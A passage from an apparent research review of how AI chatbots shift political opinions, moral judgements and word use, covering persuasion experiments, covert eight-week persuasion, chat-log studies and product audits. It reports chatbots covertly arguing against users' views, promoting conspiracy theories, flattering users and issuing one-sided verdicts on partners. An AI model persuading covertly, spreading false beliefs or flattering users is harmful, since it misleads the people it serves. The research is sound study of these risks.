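Voters in real campaigns changed their views less. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a six-minute conversation shifted Americans' support for a presidential candidate by almost 4 points out of 100. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. These figures measure different things, since a person's support for a candidate can rise by 4 points without changing their vote. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier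 Large Language Models*, directly compared language models with standard campaign advertisements among 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### What remains weeks later

Only some of these experiments measured opinions again later. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that more than 42,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed several hundred issues with 19 models, and that their opinions moved by about 10 points out of 100. The paper itself reports that, in one part of the project, researchers recontacted people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the effect remained for one set of chats and 42% for another, or roughly 4 points.

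Two studies from 2026 looked at hostility between parties instead of opinions on policy. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group met a chatbot from their own party that agreed. Among people who met a chatbot from the other party that agreed, the gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 5.3 points more than in the comparison group, about 11% of its original size. Their position on the issue did not change. Hruschka and Appel had hypothesised this combination of less hostility and no persuasion.

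*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) compared Democrats who talked to a chatbot playing a typical Republican with Democrats who chatted about cats and dogs. The first group felt warmer towards Republicans immediately afterwards, but a week later hardly any difference remained.

The table sets these results beside Thomas Costello's 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories, in which conversations with ChatGPT cut belief by a fifth.

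| Study | What changed | Sample | Delay | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 conspiracy experiment | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2,190 across the whole study | Two months | No significant fall |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Opinions on policy | GPT-4o users in one part of the study | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Kim and colleagues | Hostility between parties | 1,983, of whom 1,627 returned | At least four weeks | None detectable |
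| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | 1,104 Democrats | One week | 11%, not distinguishable from none |

虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, mentions that a flaw was found in the analysis behind the conspiracy theory research, the most impressive entry. It is unclear whether the flaw affected the two-month result. Newer experiments have found immediate effects of a similar size, but that doesn't confirm that the effects last.

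"None detectable" also doesn't rule out some persistence. In Kim and colleagues' study, the immediate fall of 5.3 points had a margin of error of about 1.7 points. With fewer people at the follow-up, the margin would be about 2, so more than a third of the original effect could have remained without being statistically significant. The hostility result therefore doesn't clearly conflict with the 36% to 42% for policy opinions. Lira Luttges and colleagues combined two of their experiments and found a small remaining effect after a week (d = 0.12), perhaps a quarter of the original, mostly among the most extreme partisans.

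Dropout could push these figures in either direction. Suppose that 70% of participants return and have kept 40% of the change on average. The true figure would be 28% if those who left had kept none of the change, and 58% if they had kept all of it. Kim and colleagues got 82% of their participants back, presented the follow-up as an unrelated survey, and found no sign that dropout differed between conditions or by party, race, sex or level of education. Dropout is therefore unlikely to have distorted the comparison between conditions, though people who had changed their minds could still have left more often than people who had not.

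A second limitation is that the month-long figure for policy opinions comes only from people who talked to GPT-4o, and later models persuade more. If the additional persuasion comes from presenting many facts that people soon forget, a smaller share of it might last.

Effects on factual beliefs, opinions and feelings have lasted for different lengths of time, but nobody can yet attribute this to the kind of belief, because the experiments also differ in topic, length and comparison group. Kim and colleagues found that even two changes in beliefs about what others think differed in persistence. People whose chatbot claimed to belong to their own party but disagreed with them came to see their party as further from their own position, and 73% of that change remained after a month. Others came to see the opposing party as much closer to them after talking to a chatbot that claimed to belong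 to it and agreed with them, but that change did not last. In the moral experiment by Lyu and colleagues, more than half of the effect remained after two weeks.

The effects of persuasion may fade whether it comes from a chatbot or a person. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with human persuasion on issues such as the minimum wage. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the two did not differ in effectiveness immediately or five weeks later.

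If 40% of the effect remains after a month, the effects of repeated conversations could still accumulate. If every conversation moved an opinion by 10 points and people had one a month, the total shift would approach 17 points just after a conversation and 7 just before the next. With one conversation a week and the same rate of fading, it would approach 49 points just after a conversation, about half the scale. A shift that large is hard to believe, which suggests that later conversations on the same subject persuade much less than the first. None of the follow-ups in the table tested this, because they all measured the remaining effect of a single session.

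A short-lived effect can also matter if someone acts on it before it fades. Lira Luttges and colleagues offered people a choice between three minutes of conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of thinking about their own death. After chatting about cats and dogs, 61% chose the conversation, compared with 67% after chatting with a bot that represented the other party. Someone who has that conversation may learn something that lasts longer than the initial effect.

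### Undoing a false belief

None of these follow-ups tested for lock-in, because nobody challenged the new opinions in the meantime. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) included such a challenge in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and then had a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argue for or against it. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The people who had heard the case for the theory then learned that the AI had misled them, and had a second conversation in which it rebutted its own false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its level before the experiment.

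Individual beliefs could change dramatically. In a second experiment, with ordinary GPT-4o, one participant was initially 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the chatbot argued for this, and fell to 10% after the correction.

This is good evidence that a belief formed in a conversation with a chatbot can still be corrected soon afterwards. But the correction came within the same session, from a system that could identify exactly which claims had been false, and it included an admission of deceit. In ordinary life, a false belief might go unchallenged for months, during which it could influence related beliefs and the person might defend it to friends. The participants had also picked theories about which they had no firm opinion. Someone who has believed a theory for ten years may react quite differently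 to the same rebuttal.

Costello and colleagues also found that accurate arguments are not automatically more persuasive. Ordinary GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards and raised belief by 11.9 points. An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise to about 4.6 points, while arguments against conspiracy theories remained nearly as effective. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. So protection against false beliefs came from decisions by developers and researchers rather than from people's ability to spot a bad argument.

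The researchers also had participants write mock social media posts. A chatbot arguing against a conspiracy had a large positive effect on what people wrote, while one arguing for a conspiracy had little effect. If real posts follow this pattern, false beliefs that people get from chatbots are less likely than true ones to end up in the training data of later models.

These conversations appear to persuade people through evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of a chatbot that argued against conspiracy beliefs. A version that was not told to persuade, and only gave relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. A version told to persuade without evidence did much worse. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

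### Chatbots that agree

Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their political views, and conversations with one that disagreed had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot more and considered it unbiased, but they thought the disagreeing one was highly biased.

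The one-sided facts in sycophantic replies made people more extreme, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. A company could therefore, in principle, remove much of the harm without losing users by keeping its chatbot warm but having it mention evidence on both sides.

The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots can harden opinions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that the chatbot could increase it. One possible explanation is that many people were already near the top of the confidence scale, so they could lose far more confidence than they could gain. Another is that reciting arguments for a view may have a different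 effect from praising the user's own reasoning.

The long-run effect depends on which of these results is more typical. If flattery reliably makes people more extreme, populations should polarise. If chatbots mostly reduce confidence, people may become easier for the next speaker to persuade, and networks amplify small biases more when people are less attached to their opinions. The three-week trial of personal advice found no increase in certainty among people using a flattering model. This is mild evidence against flattery making people steadily more certain, although the trial's topics were not political.

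### Eight weeks of covert argument

In the conversation experiments so far, people had to discuss a set subject with the chatbot, though they could sometimes choose which one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let participants decide what to talk about. They preregistered the study and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three conditions.

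1. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the view that the user already held, without revealing that it was doing so.
2. Another group used the chatbot without this modification.
3. The last group also used the unmodified chatbot, but then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

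Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with only two possible answers about the policy, these effects amounted to 1 and 21 percentage points. (If answers followed a bell curve and opinion was evenly divided, 0.36 standard deviations would carry only about 14% of people across the middle. The 21 points suggest that many participants were close to the dividing line.)

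If the three groups were the same size and nobody dropped out, the smaller estimate, 0.034 standard deviations, would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.09. Adjusting for people's earlier answers could reduce that to around 0.05, if those answers predicted the later ones well. Either way, an effect that small is hard to distinguish from zero, but a true effect above 0.12, a third of the open conversation's effect, would be unlikely.

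The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the effect is small compared with that of open persuasion. It is less clear that the effect is small by political standards, since campaigns spend heavily on advertising to get a shift of about one percentage point.

#### Why so little

The most obvious explanation is that the policy seldom came up. If a covert argument were as powerful as an open conversation and its effect did not fade, a result of 0.034 would mean that the chatbot had argued with only about one participant in eleven. If 40% of the effect lasted until the final measurement, the share would be about one in four. Such numbers are plausible because few people use chatbots for news. Low exposure and ordinary fading could therefore explain the whole result, even if covert argument is as effective as open argument.

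Covert argument may also be weaker. A chatbot that must stay inconspicuous cannot produce 300 words of statistics in every reply to a user who only wants help summarising an article about tariffs. Short messages can still persuade, though. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI that had to write about 50 words at a time was as persuasive as well-trained debaters. But its partners spent the whole conversation on one policy, whereas someone summarising an article might read a single objection and move on. The secrecy itself probably makes little difference, since in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not weaken the effect.

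During the eight weeks, participants presumably also read the news and talked to their families. Random assignment makes these influences similar in every group, so they cannot by themselves create or hide a difference between groups. They could still weaken the chatbot's effect. A person who hears one objection to her view from a chatbot and ten arguments for it from friends will probably end up with her original opinion.

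Fading can explain part of the gap between the open and covert effects, but not all of it. The open conversation came after the period of ordinary use. If the researchers asked about the policy soon afterwards, the conversation's effect had hardly any time to fade, while the effect of a covert argument in the first week had seven weeks. If the open conversation's effect fell to 36% to 42% of its original size after a month, as in the British study, it would still be between 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations, about four times the covert effect.

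If exposure was the limiting factor, people who discuss politics with chatbots a lot could be several times more affected than the average participant, but they have less reason to worry if covert argument is weak even when it occurs. Researchers could test this by comparing the opinions of people in the first two groups who raised the policy equally often. A large difference among those who raised it often, and none among the rest, would point to exposure.

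### What eight weeks cannot settle

The covert chatbot argued about a single policy. A model with a consistent political leaning would affect many opinions at once. If it shifted opinion by one percentage point on each of 50 policies, each person would change half an answer on average. The opinions might also reinforce each other. Someone who comes to doubt both a minimum wage and rent control may start to doubt government intervention in general, which would affect her views on policies the chatbot never mentioned.

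The chatbot also argued against whatever each user believed, whereas a typical bias would favour one side. Supporters and opponents therefore moved towards each other, and the average opinion could have stayed the same. A chatbot that favoured one side would challenge some users and encourage others. Its effect on the population's average might be larger than the experiment suggests, or smaller if encouragement does little, as *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* implies.

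Extrapolating from eight weeks to several years is also hard, because the same result is consistent with very different long-run effects. If nothing faded and every eight weeks added another 0.034 standard deviations, the total would be 0.22 after a year. If only 40% of any change survived each month, the effect would already have reached more than four-fifths of its maximum after eight weeks and would level off at about 0.04. A second measurement after four weeks could in principle have helped to distinguish these two cases, but with effects this small it would have required a much larger sample.

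The experiment also did not measure the influence of an ordinary chatbot, because the comparison group used one too. Any leaning that both versions shared would cancel out, and detecting it would require a group that used no chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which compared models instructed to argue for a side with models that provided information in their usual way. The instructions made the models much more persuasive. Without them, the models had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

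That is reassuring about a model's unintended bias, at least when people ask for information. It is less reassuring about writing, because the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested altered users' posts without being told to favour a side. The co-writing experiments used deliberately biased assistants, and none of them shows whether the milder, accidental bias of a commercial editor changes what its users believe after months of use.

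Another gap in the evidence is the effect on young people. The covert chatbot experiment relied on participants having an existing view for the chatbot to argue against. A fifteen-year-old who has never thought about tariffs may get her first opinion on them from a chatbot. She would have no earlier opinion to drift back to or, in the terms of the mathematical models, to be stubborn about, so even the direction of the long-run effect could depend on what she happens to ask first.

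### Does persuasion carry over into ordinary life?

Velez and colleagues conclude from their results that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because chatbots cannot force anyone into an open political debate. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues similarly that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive.

The Chinese commentary describes a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI about politics. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns that experimented with AI text messages in 2026, both to hear from more voters and to persuade them. Citing that report, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot. Of those, 10% to 20% continued the conversation for an hour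 or more. Even if everyone who replied had shifted as much as the participants in the open conversation, the campaign would have gained about 0.4 percentage points among the voters it contacted.

Chen and colleagues accounted for this obstacle in their 2025 cost estimates. To be persuaded, people must both receive a message and accept it, and an experiment that pays people to read measures only acceptance. Simon reports their result as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with language models, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would matter to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the largest effects in experiments might suggest.

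Tadepalli goes further and says that experimental persuasion does not translate to the real world at all. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. He also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. Many of the five in OpenAI's first report replied to their own posts because nobody else did, and none rose above the second level of a six-point scale of impact.

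This evidence is weaker than it looks. AI-generated advertisements are fixed messages, which the experiments found less persuasive than conversation. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the spending. If it gained them one point, a four-point polling error in the other direction would hide the gain. The influence operations in OpenAI's first report also used much older models. The low response to campaign chatbots is better evidence because it concerns the same kind of conversation as the experiments.

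Science Media Centre Spain points out three limitations of the election experiments by Lin and colleagues: the participants had volunteered, they knew they were talking to a chatbot in a study, and nobody measured how they voted. The opinions people report to a researcher may have little to do with what they later do.

Some experiments have found effects on behaviour as well as on stated opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. However, the petition study found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, so the size of a conversation's effect on opinion may not indicate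 how much action it will produce. Signing a petition or giving money on the spot also happens before the conversation's effect has had time to fade, whereas voting usually happens later.

People may also be more willing to give their attention to a chatbot than to a person. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured how many minutes of thinking about their own death people would accept to avoid three minutes with a political opponent. People would accept 9.7 minutes when the opponent was a person and 5.1 when it was an AI, so they still found the AI unpleasant enough to avoid, but much less so. This advantage could help a service that offers such conversations to people already using it, but it would not help a campaign whose texts voters delete unread.

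Much of this dispute is about campaigns and propagandists, who have to interrupt people to reach them. Users of ordinary chatbots start the conversation themselves, though they may not bring up politics. The eight-week experiment is the best available evidence of how much that limits persuasion on a single issue, but its average includes people who never mentioned the policy along with any who asked about it repeatedly. Mia Taylor raised the subject herself when she photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. For someone like her, the open conversation may be a better guide to how far her opinion could move that day, and the follow-up studies to how much of the change would remain a month later.

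## Evidence from chat logs, audits, surveys and public language

To learn what happens when users raise a subject themselves, researchers have to rely on records of ordinary use: chat logs, the answers that commercial products give, and how people talk and write afterwards. These records cover far more people than any experiment, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused a change.

### How often people hand over the verdict

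The users who asked a chatbot's permission to date or spend money appear in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude during one week of December 2025. The study also measured how common such behaviour was by having a Claude model rate conversations from "none" to "severe" on how far the user left questions of right and wrong to the chatbot. A user who regularly asked whether she was a good person would be rated "moderate", and one who said she trusted only Claude's ethical guidance "severe".

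Severe cases made up about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate ones 1 in 210 and mild ones 1 in 70, according to Anthropic. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases among them. The researchers also rated the risk that a conversation would lead to false beliefs or to actions the user might regret. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

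These rates depend on the rater. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test, because on a four-level scale a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases.

In 7,883 conversations, users relied on Claude's moral judgement to a moderate or severe degree. They nearly always asked Claude for a verdict, most often about someone they knew. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story, and users rarely objected. Their reliance usually stayed steady throughout a conversation, whereas conversations that encouraged false beliefs tended to escalate. The spirals that Chandra and colleagues modelled may therefore be more of a danger for factual beliefs than for moral verdicts, at least within a single conversation.

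Users rarely objected in these conversations, partly because the researchers selected for people who deferred. Anthropic's study of personal guidance selected conversations by topic instead, and users pushed back in 21% of those about relationships. Claude flattered or gave in to users in 18% of guidance conversations with pushback, compared with 9% of those without. So users and models influence each other in conversations about ordinary advice, as they did in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

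Changes in users' values are much harder to detect. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user writing that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me". It found signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018% of conversations and of adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, but no case in which a user had clearly taken on moral judgements that were not their own.

This is very weak evidence that values stayed the same. The method could detect a change only if the user noticed it, disliked it and told Claude about it in the same conversation. Someone who had fully adopted Claude's standards would judge the change by those standards and probably wouldn't regret it. The researchers also couldn't link a person's conversations, so they couldn't see whether that person judged their next quarrel differently.

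Users tended to like the conversations in which they deferred to the model. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users showed regret about a judgement or an action. The rated conversations therefore apparently included a few regretted moral judgements, unlike the main sample.

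Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic cannot say why, but one possible reason is that people have fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about as models improve. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations involve heavy deference and 500 are complaints about mistakes. If the complaints fall to 100 and the number of conversations with heavy deference stays the same, their share rises from 5% to 8.3%.

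If companies train chatbots on such ratings, the chatbots could learn to encourage more deference. The researchers tested one part of this process, the preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will like. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used an ordinary preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies took over the user's judgement about as often as replies picked at random, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage deference in this test.

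Logs also contain little evidence of what people do after they close the chat. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or other sources. The true share is probably higher, because few people have a reason to tell a chatbot who else they have asked.

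### Did people's topics narrow?

If a feedback loop were making people's ideas more alike, what they type to chatbots might become less varied over time. Qiu and colleagues, whose theorem gives conditions for lock-in, looked for such a decline in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered access to OpenAI's models. The collection contains 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over about a year.

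A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and software arranged them in a tree in which related concepts share a branch. Another model picked out the 2.5% that had most to do with morality, politics or religion, which the paper calls value-laden. To measure how varied users' concepts were, the researchers considered pairs of concepts drawn at random and found the smallest branch that contained both:

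diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size / branch size) / log(tree size)

Diversity ranges from 0, when everyone mentions the same concept, to 1, when all pairs are unrelated and the smallest branch they share is the whole tree.

This measure is very sensitive to repetition. Suppose the tree contains a million concepts and nearly all pairs are unrelated. If one concept accounts for 1% of all mentions, one pair in 10,000 is identical, and diversity drops from 1 to 0.67. If the concept accounts for 10% of mentions, diversity drops to 0.33. A war or an election that many people ask about could therefore lower diversity substantially without any influence from the chatbot.

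Qiu and colleagues first tested whether diversity fell over time. For value-laden concepts, it fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. If chatbots were narrowing people's ideas generally, both should have fallen. Users may have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, but the researchers doubt that this explains the difference for value-laden concepts. Across all concepts, diversity fell with both models.

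The second test was for a bend in the trend on the dates when the website replaced a model with a newer version. OpenAI had trained each new version on more recent human data, so a feedback loop should make diversity fall faster after each switch. The method, called a regression kink design, assumes that other influences, such as a growing user base or the approaching end of the school year, change the trend gradually. A sharp bend on the date of a switch therefore suggests that the switch caused it.

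On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. The earlier GPT-3.5 switch gave the same result on all six measures the researchers tried. For the later switch, only two of the six results were significant, and one pointed the other way.

If these bends are real, they show that people used the new version differently, but not that they did so because it had learned from earlier users. A new version may also refuse different requests or be better at different tasks, and people may take weeks to adapt. For example, if it declined to write political satire, users would gradually stop asking for it, and political topics would become less varied. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence early-stage.

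The paper also tests whether the same thing happened to individuals, using the most active 1% of users (about 1,700 people) and controlling for language, time and other differences. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), and the paper treats the two significant measures as secondary because they ignore how concepts are related. The agreement among the six measures is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, since they all describe the same conversations.

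### Topics are not opinions

Even a clear fall in the diversity of topics would be weak evidence of what people believe. Suppose that the five people who rated lending to a brother at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 all ask a chatbot about such a loan. Topic diversity is 0, but they disagree as much as ever. If one later asks about an inheritance, another about babysitting and a third about a wedding, diversity rises, even if all five have by then adopted the chatbot's view of the loan.

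A request in a chat log may also not reflect the user's own views. A student who asks for ten arguments against euthanasia may have an essay due, and a novelist may want dialogue for a bigot. Some people behave differently because they think a model is learning from them. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an experiment at Washington University in which people split money with a partner. Those who thought their choices would train an AI were more likely to reject an unfair offer, even though this cost them money, and they continued to do so later when no AI was involved. Training data may therefore contain the norms people want to teach a model rather than the ones they would otherwise follow.

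A better use of WildChat would be to find people who raised the same issue months apart and score their position each time. There may be few of them, but the standard deviation of their positions would measure convergence directly.

### One line in X's instructions

Audits avoid some of these problems by studying the chatbot's side of the exchange. Researchers give a product fixed inputs and measure its outputs. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses Grok to give readers context for other people's posts. The company publishes the instructions that Grok receives, so the researchers could send Grok the same ones.

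The researchers chose 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. They asked Grok about each post five times, and it returned three one-sentence claims each time, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported its position and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half of the claims supported its position and 4% opposed it. The difference in support, which the paper calls the support bias, was 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38. A similar measure of bias for opposing claims was much smaller, at 0.04, in the same direction.

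The instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good answer. The researchers removed each in turn and repeated the test. One guideline was for Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid of what others think.) Adding it to the other three raised the support bias by 0.20, which was most of that bias. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant. By contrast, a guideline to include relevant scientific studies made the claims less neutral on both sides.

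This complicates the argument from a common source. The models that edited posts mostly leaned the same way, and Gemma's edits made posts on the subject of abortion more favourable to abortion. Grok leaned the other way because of one line that X added. Companies that start with similar models can therefore expose their users to quite different slants, and the views of people on different platforms might diverge.

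Grok also supported the post it was explaining far more often than it contradicted it. Readers who follow mostly pro-life accounts would therefore see further support for their side, as would readers who follow mostly pro-choice accounts, though they would see less of it. In the models of edited posts, the LLM drew every opinion towards a neutral point, but explanations like Grok's might push the two sides further apart while favouring the pro-life side.

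The audit has no data on readers, so it can't show whether any changed their minds. It also covers only one topic, and the posts come from a dataset published in 2016. The researchers queried Grok through its API, which can give different answers from the public product.

### The same questions from 160 accounts

For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited 160 ChatGPT users in the four days before the 2026 midterm elections. The participants lived in five states with competitive Senate races. They installed a browser extension that used their own accounts to send ChatGPT a set of questions, such as where the candidates stood on corporate corruption, or whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most.

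Every question was asked four times from each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers needed the repeats to separate the effect of memory from chance. Two AI models from different companies, without being told which answers were personalised, rated each one from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

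With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or a bit less than a tenth of a point on that scale. If the answers' slant follows a bell curve, the average answer with memory leaned further towards the user's party than 54% of answers without memory. ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, and its sources and tone hardly changed. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, which a user would find hard to notice.

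If the answers given to Democrats and Republicans each moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side, memory widened the gap between them by 0.20 standard deviations, or about 0.17 points on a scale that is 6 points long. This small gap suggests that Democrats and Republicans who ask the same question still get much the same answer. That supports Dylan Matthews's view that chatbots behave alike for most people, and personalisation seems to do little to prevent convergence. But similar answers bring people's views together only if people believe them, and the audit did not test whether they do.

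The researchers, however, wrote the questions and gave everyone the same ones. In ordinary use, a conservative and a liberal would ask about tariffs in different words, and the wording might affect the answer more than memory does. Taylor got her recommendation only after she had asked for progressive groups and strategic options. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often still has the user's name and rough location. The audit therefore probably understates how much the answers people get in ordinary use differ by party.

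The average may also hide large differences between users. Someone who discusses politics with ChatGPT every day may get a much stronger slant than someone who has only asked it for recipes and so given it little relevant information. CITP describes the results as preliminary and is preparing a fuller report.

### Words that people picked up

The best evidence that language models have changed people's behaviour outside the chat concerns their vocabulary. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 papers from machine-learning conferences with 1,000 talks. Words that language models use unusually often, such as "significant", had become more common in both. But models may have written parts of the abstracts or improved the speakers' scripts, so the increase may not reflect a change in people's own vocabulary.

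In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied unscripted speech. They transcribed podcasts published between 2017 and April 2026 and used a classifier to discard those that sounded scripted, which left 737,083 hours of conversation. They also had GPT models polish thousands of texts written by people and noted which words the models added, with "delve" near the top of the list.

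For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers estimated how common it would have been without ChatGPT. They combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids into a mixture that had closely tracked the word's popularity before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44% more common than estimated in science and technology podcasts, about 30% more common in education and business podcasts, and only 9% more common in a general sample. It was slightly less common than estimated in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis using various earlier dates as the release date.

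An experiment with 496 people suggests that a chatbot's word choices can influence people's. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When describing pictures aloud during the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word 17% of the time. After three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's word choice.

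About four-fifths of the effect therefore persisted, but only for three minutes. The podcasts cover a much longer period. In them, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than expected, but "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below its expected level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in the general sample.

Yakura and colleagues give two reasons for this reversal. People learned that "delve" was a mark of AI writing and may have started to avoid it. OpenAI's later models also used the word less often than people do, so anyone who picked up words from them would have been less likely to pick up this one. Either could explain why use of the word fell below its old level. The difference matters for opinions, because people who avoided the word were resisting an influence they had noticed, rather than following the next model. A moral opinion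 that someone got from a chatbot is harder to recognise as such than "delve", so people might not resist it in the same way.

The spread of "delve" also followed most of a feedback loop. Models learned the word from people and overused it, and people then said it more often in conversations that later models could learn from. The loop didn't continue indefinitely because both the company and the public reacted. A company would have less reason to correct a slight moral leaning that nobody was mocking.

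### Why borrowed words do not show borrowed values

The study measured only word use. Communications of the ACM quotes Hiromu Yakura as saying that a shift in language can reshape thinking, culture and public discourse, which may be true, but the study did not test it. The word "delve" does not favour either side of any question, so a podcaster who delves into the case for abortion rights and one who delves into the case against them would both count as influenced by ChatGPT.

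People also have little reason to resist a new word. Someone who says "mug" instead of "cup" loses nothing, and her friends won't argue with her about it. Changing her mind about abortion might mean admitting she was wrong and falling out with her family. How easily people pick up vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to how easily they pick up values.

Words that express a moral judgement would be more informative. Claude described users' partners as "toxic" and "narcissistic", and someone who adopts those words may start to see more of other people's behaviour as unforgivable. Researchers could apply the podcast method to such words, although many were already spreading through social media and self-help books before 2022. They would also need to check whether speakers had become quicker to condemn, because people sometimes start using a strong word for milder things.

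Another problem with writing is that the text may no longer be the writer's own. Sourati and colleagues review studies in which language models polished Reddit posts, news articles, scientific abstracts and personal essays. The polished texts were more alike in complexity, and it was harder to predict the writer's political affiliation, personality, gender or age from them. The writers' politics had not changed, but readers of polished posts may think people are more alike than they are, much as in the models where an LLM edits what everyone sees.

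Researchers who track public opinion through social media posts could make the same mistake. If more people use language models to polish their posts every year, opinions may appear to converge even if people disagree as much as before. Sourati and colleagues add that people increasingly use language models to answer open-ended survey questions about their own beliefs, so some surveys may have this problem too.

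### Following the same people

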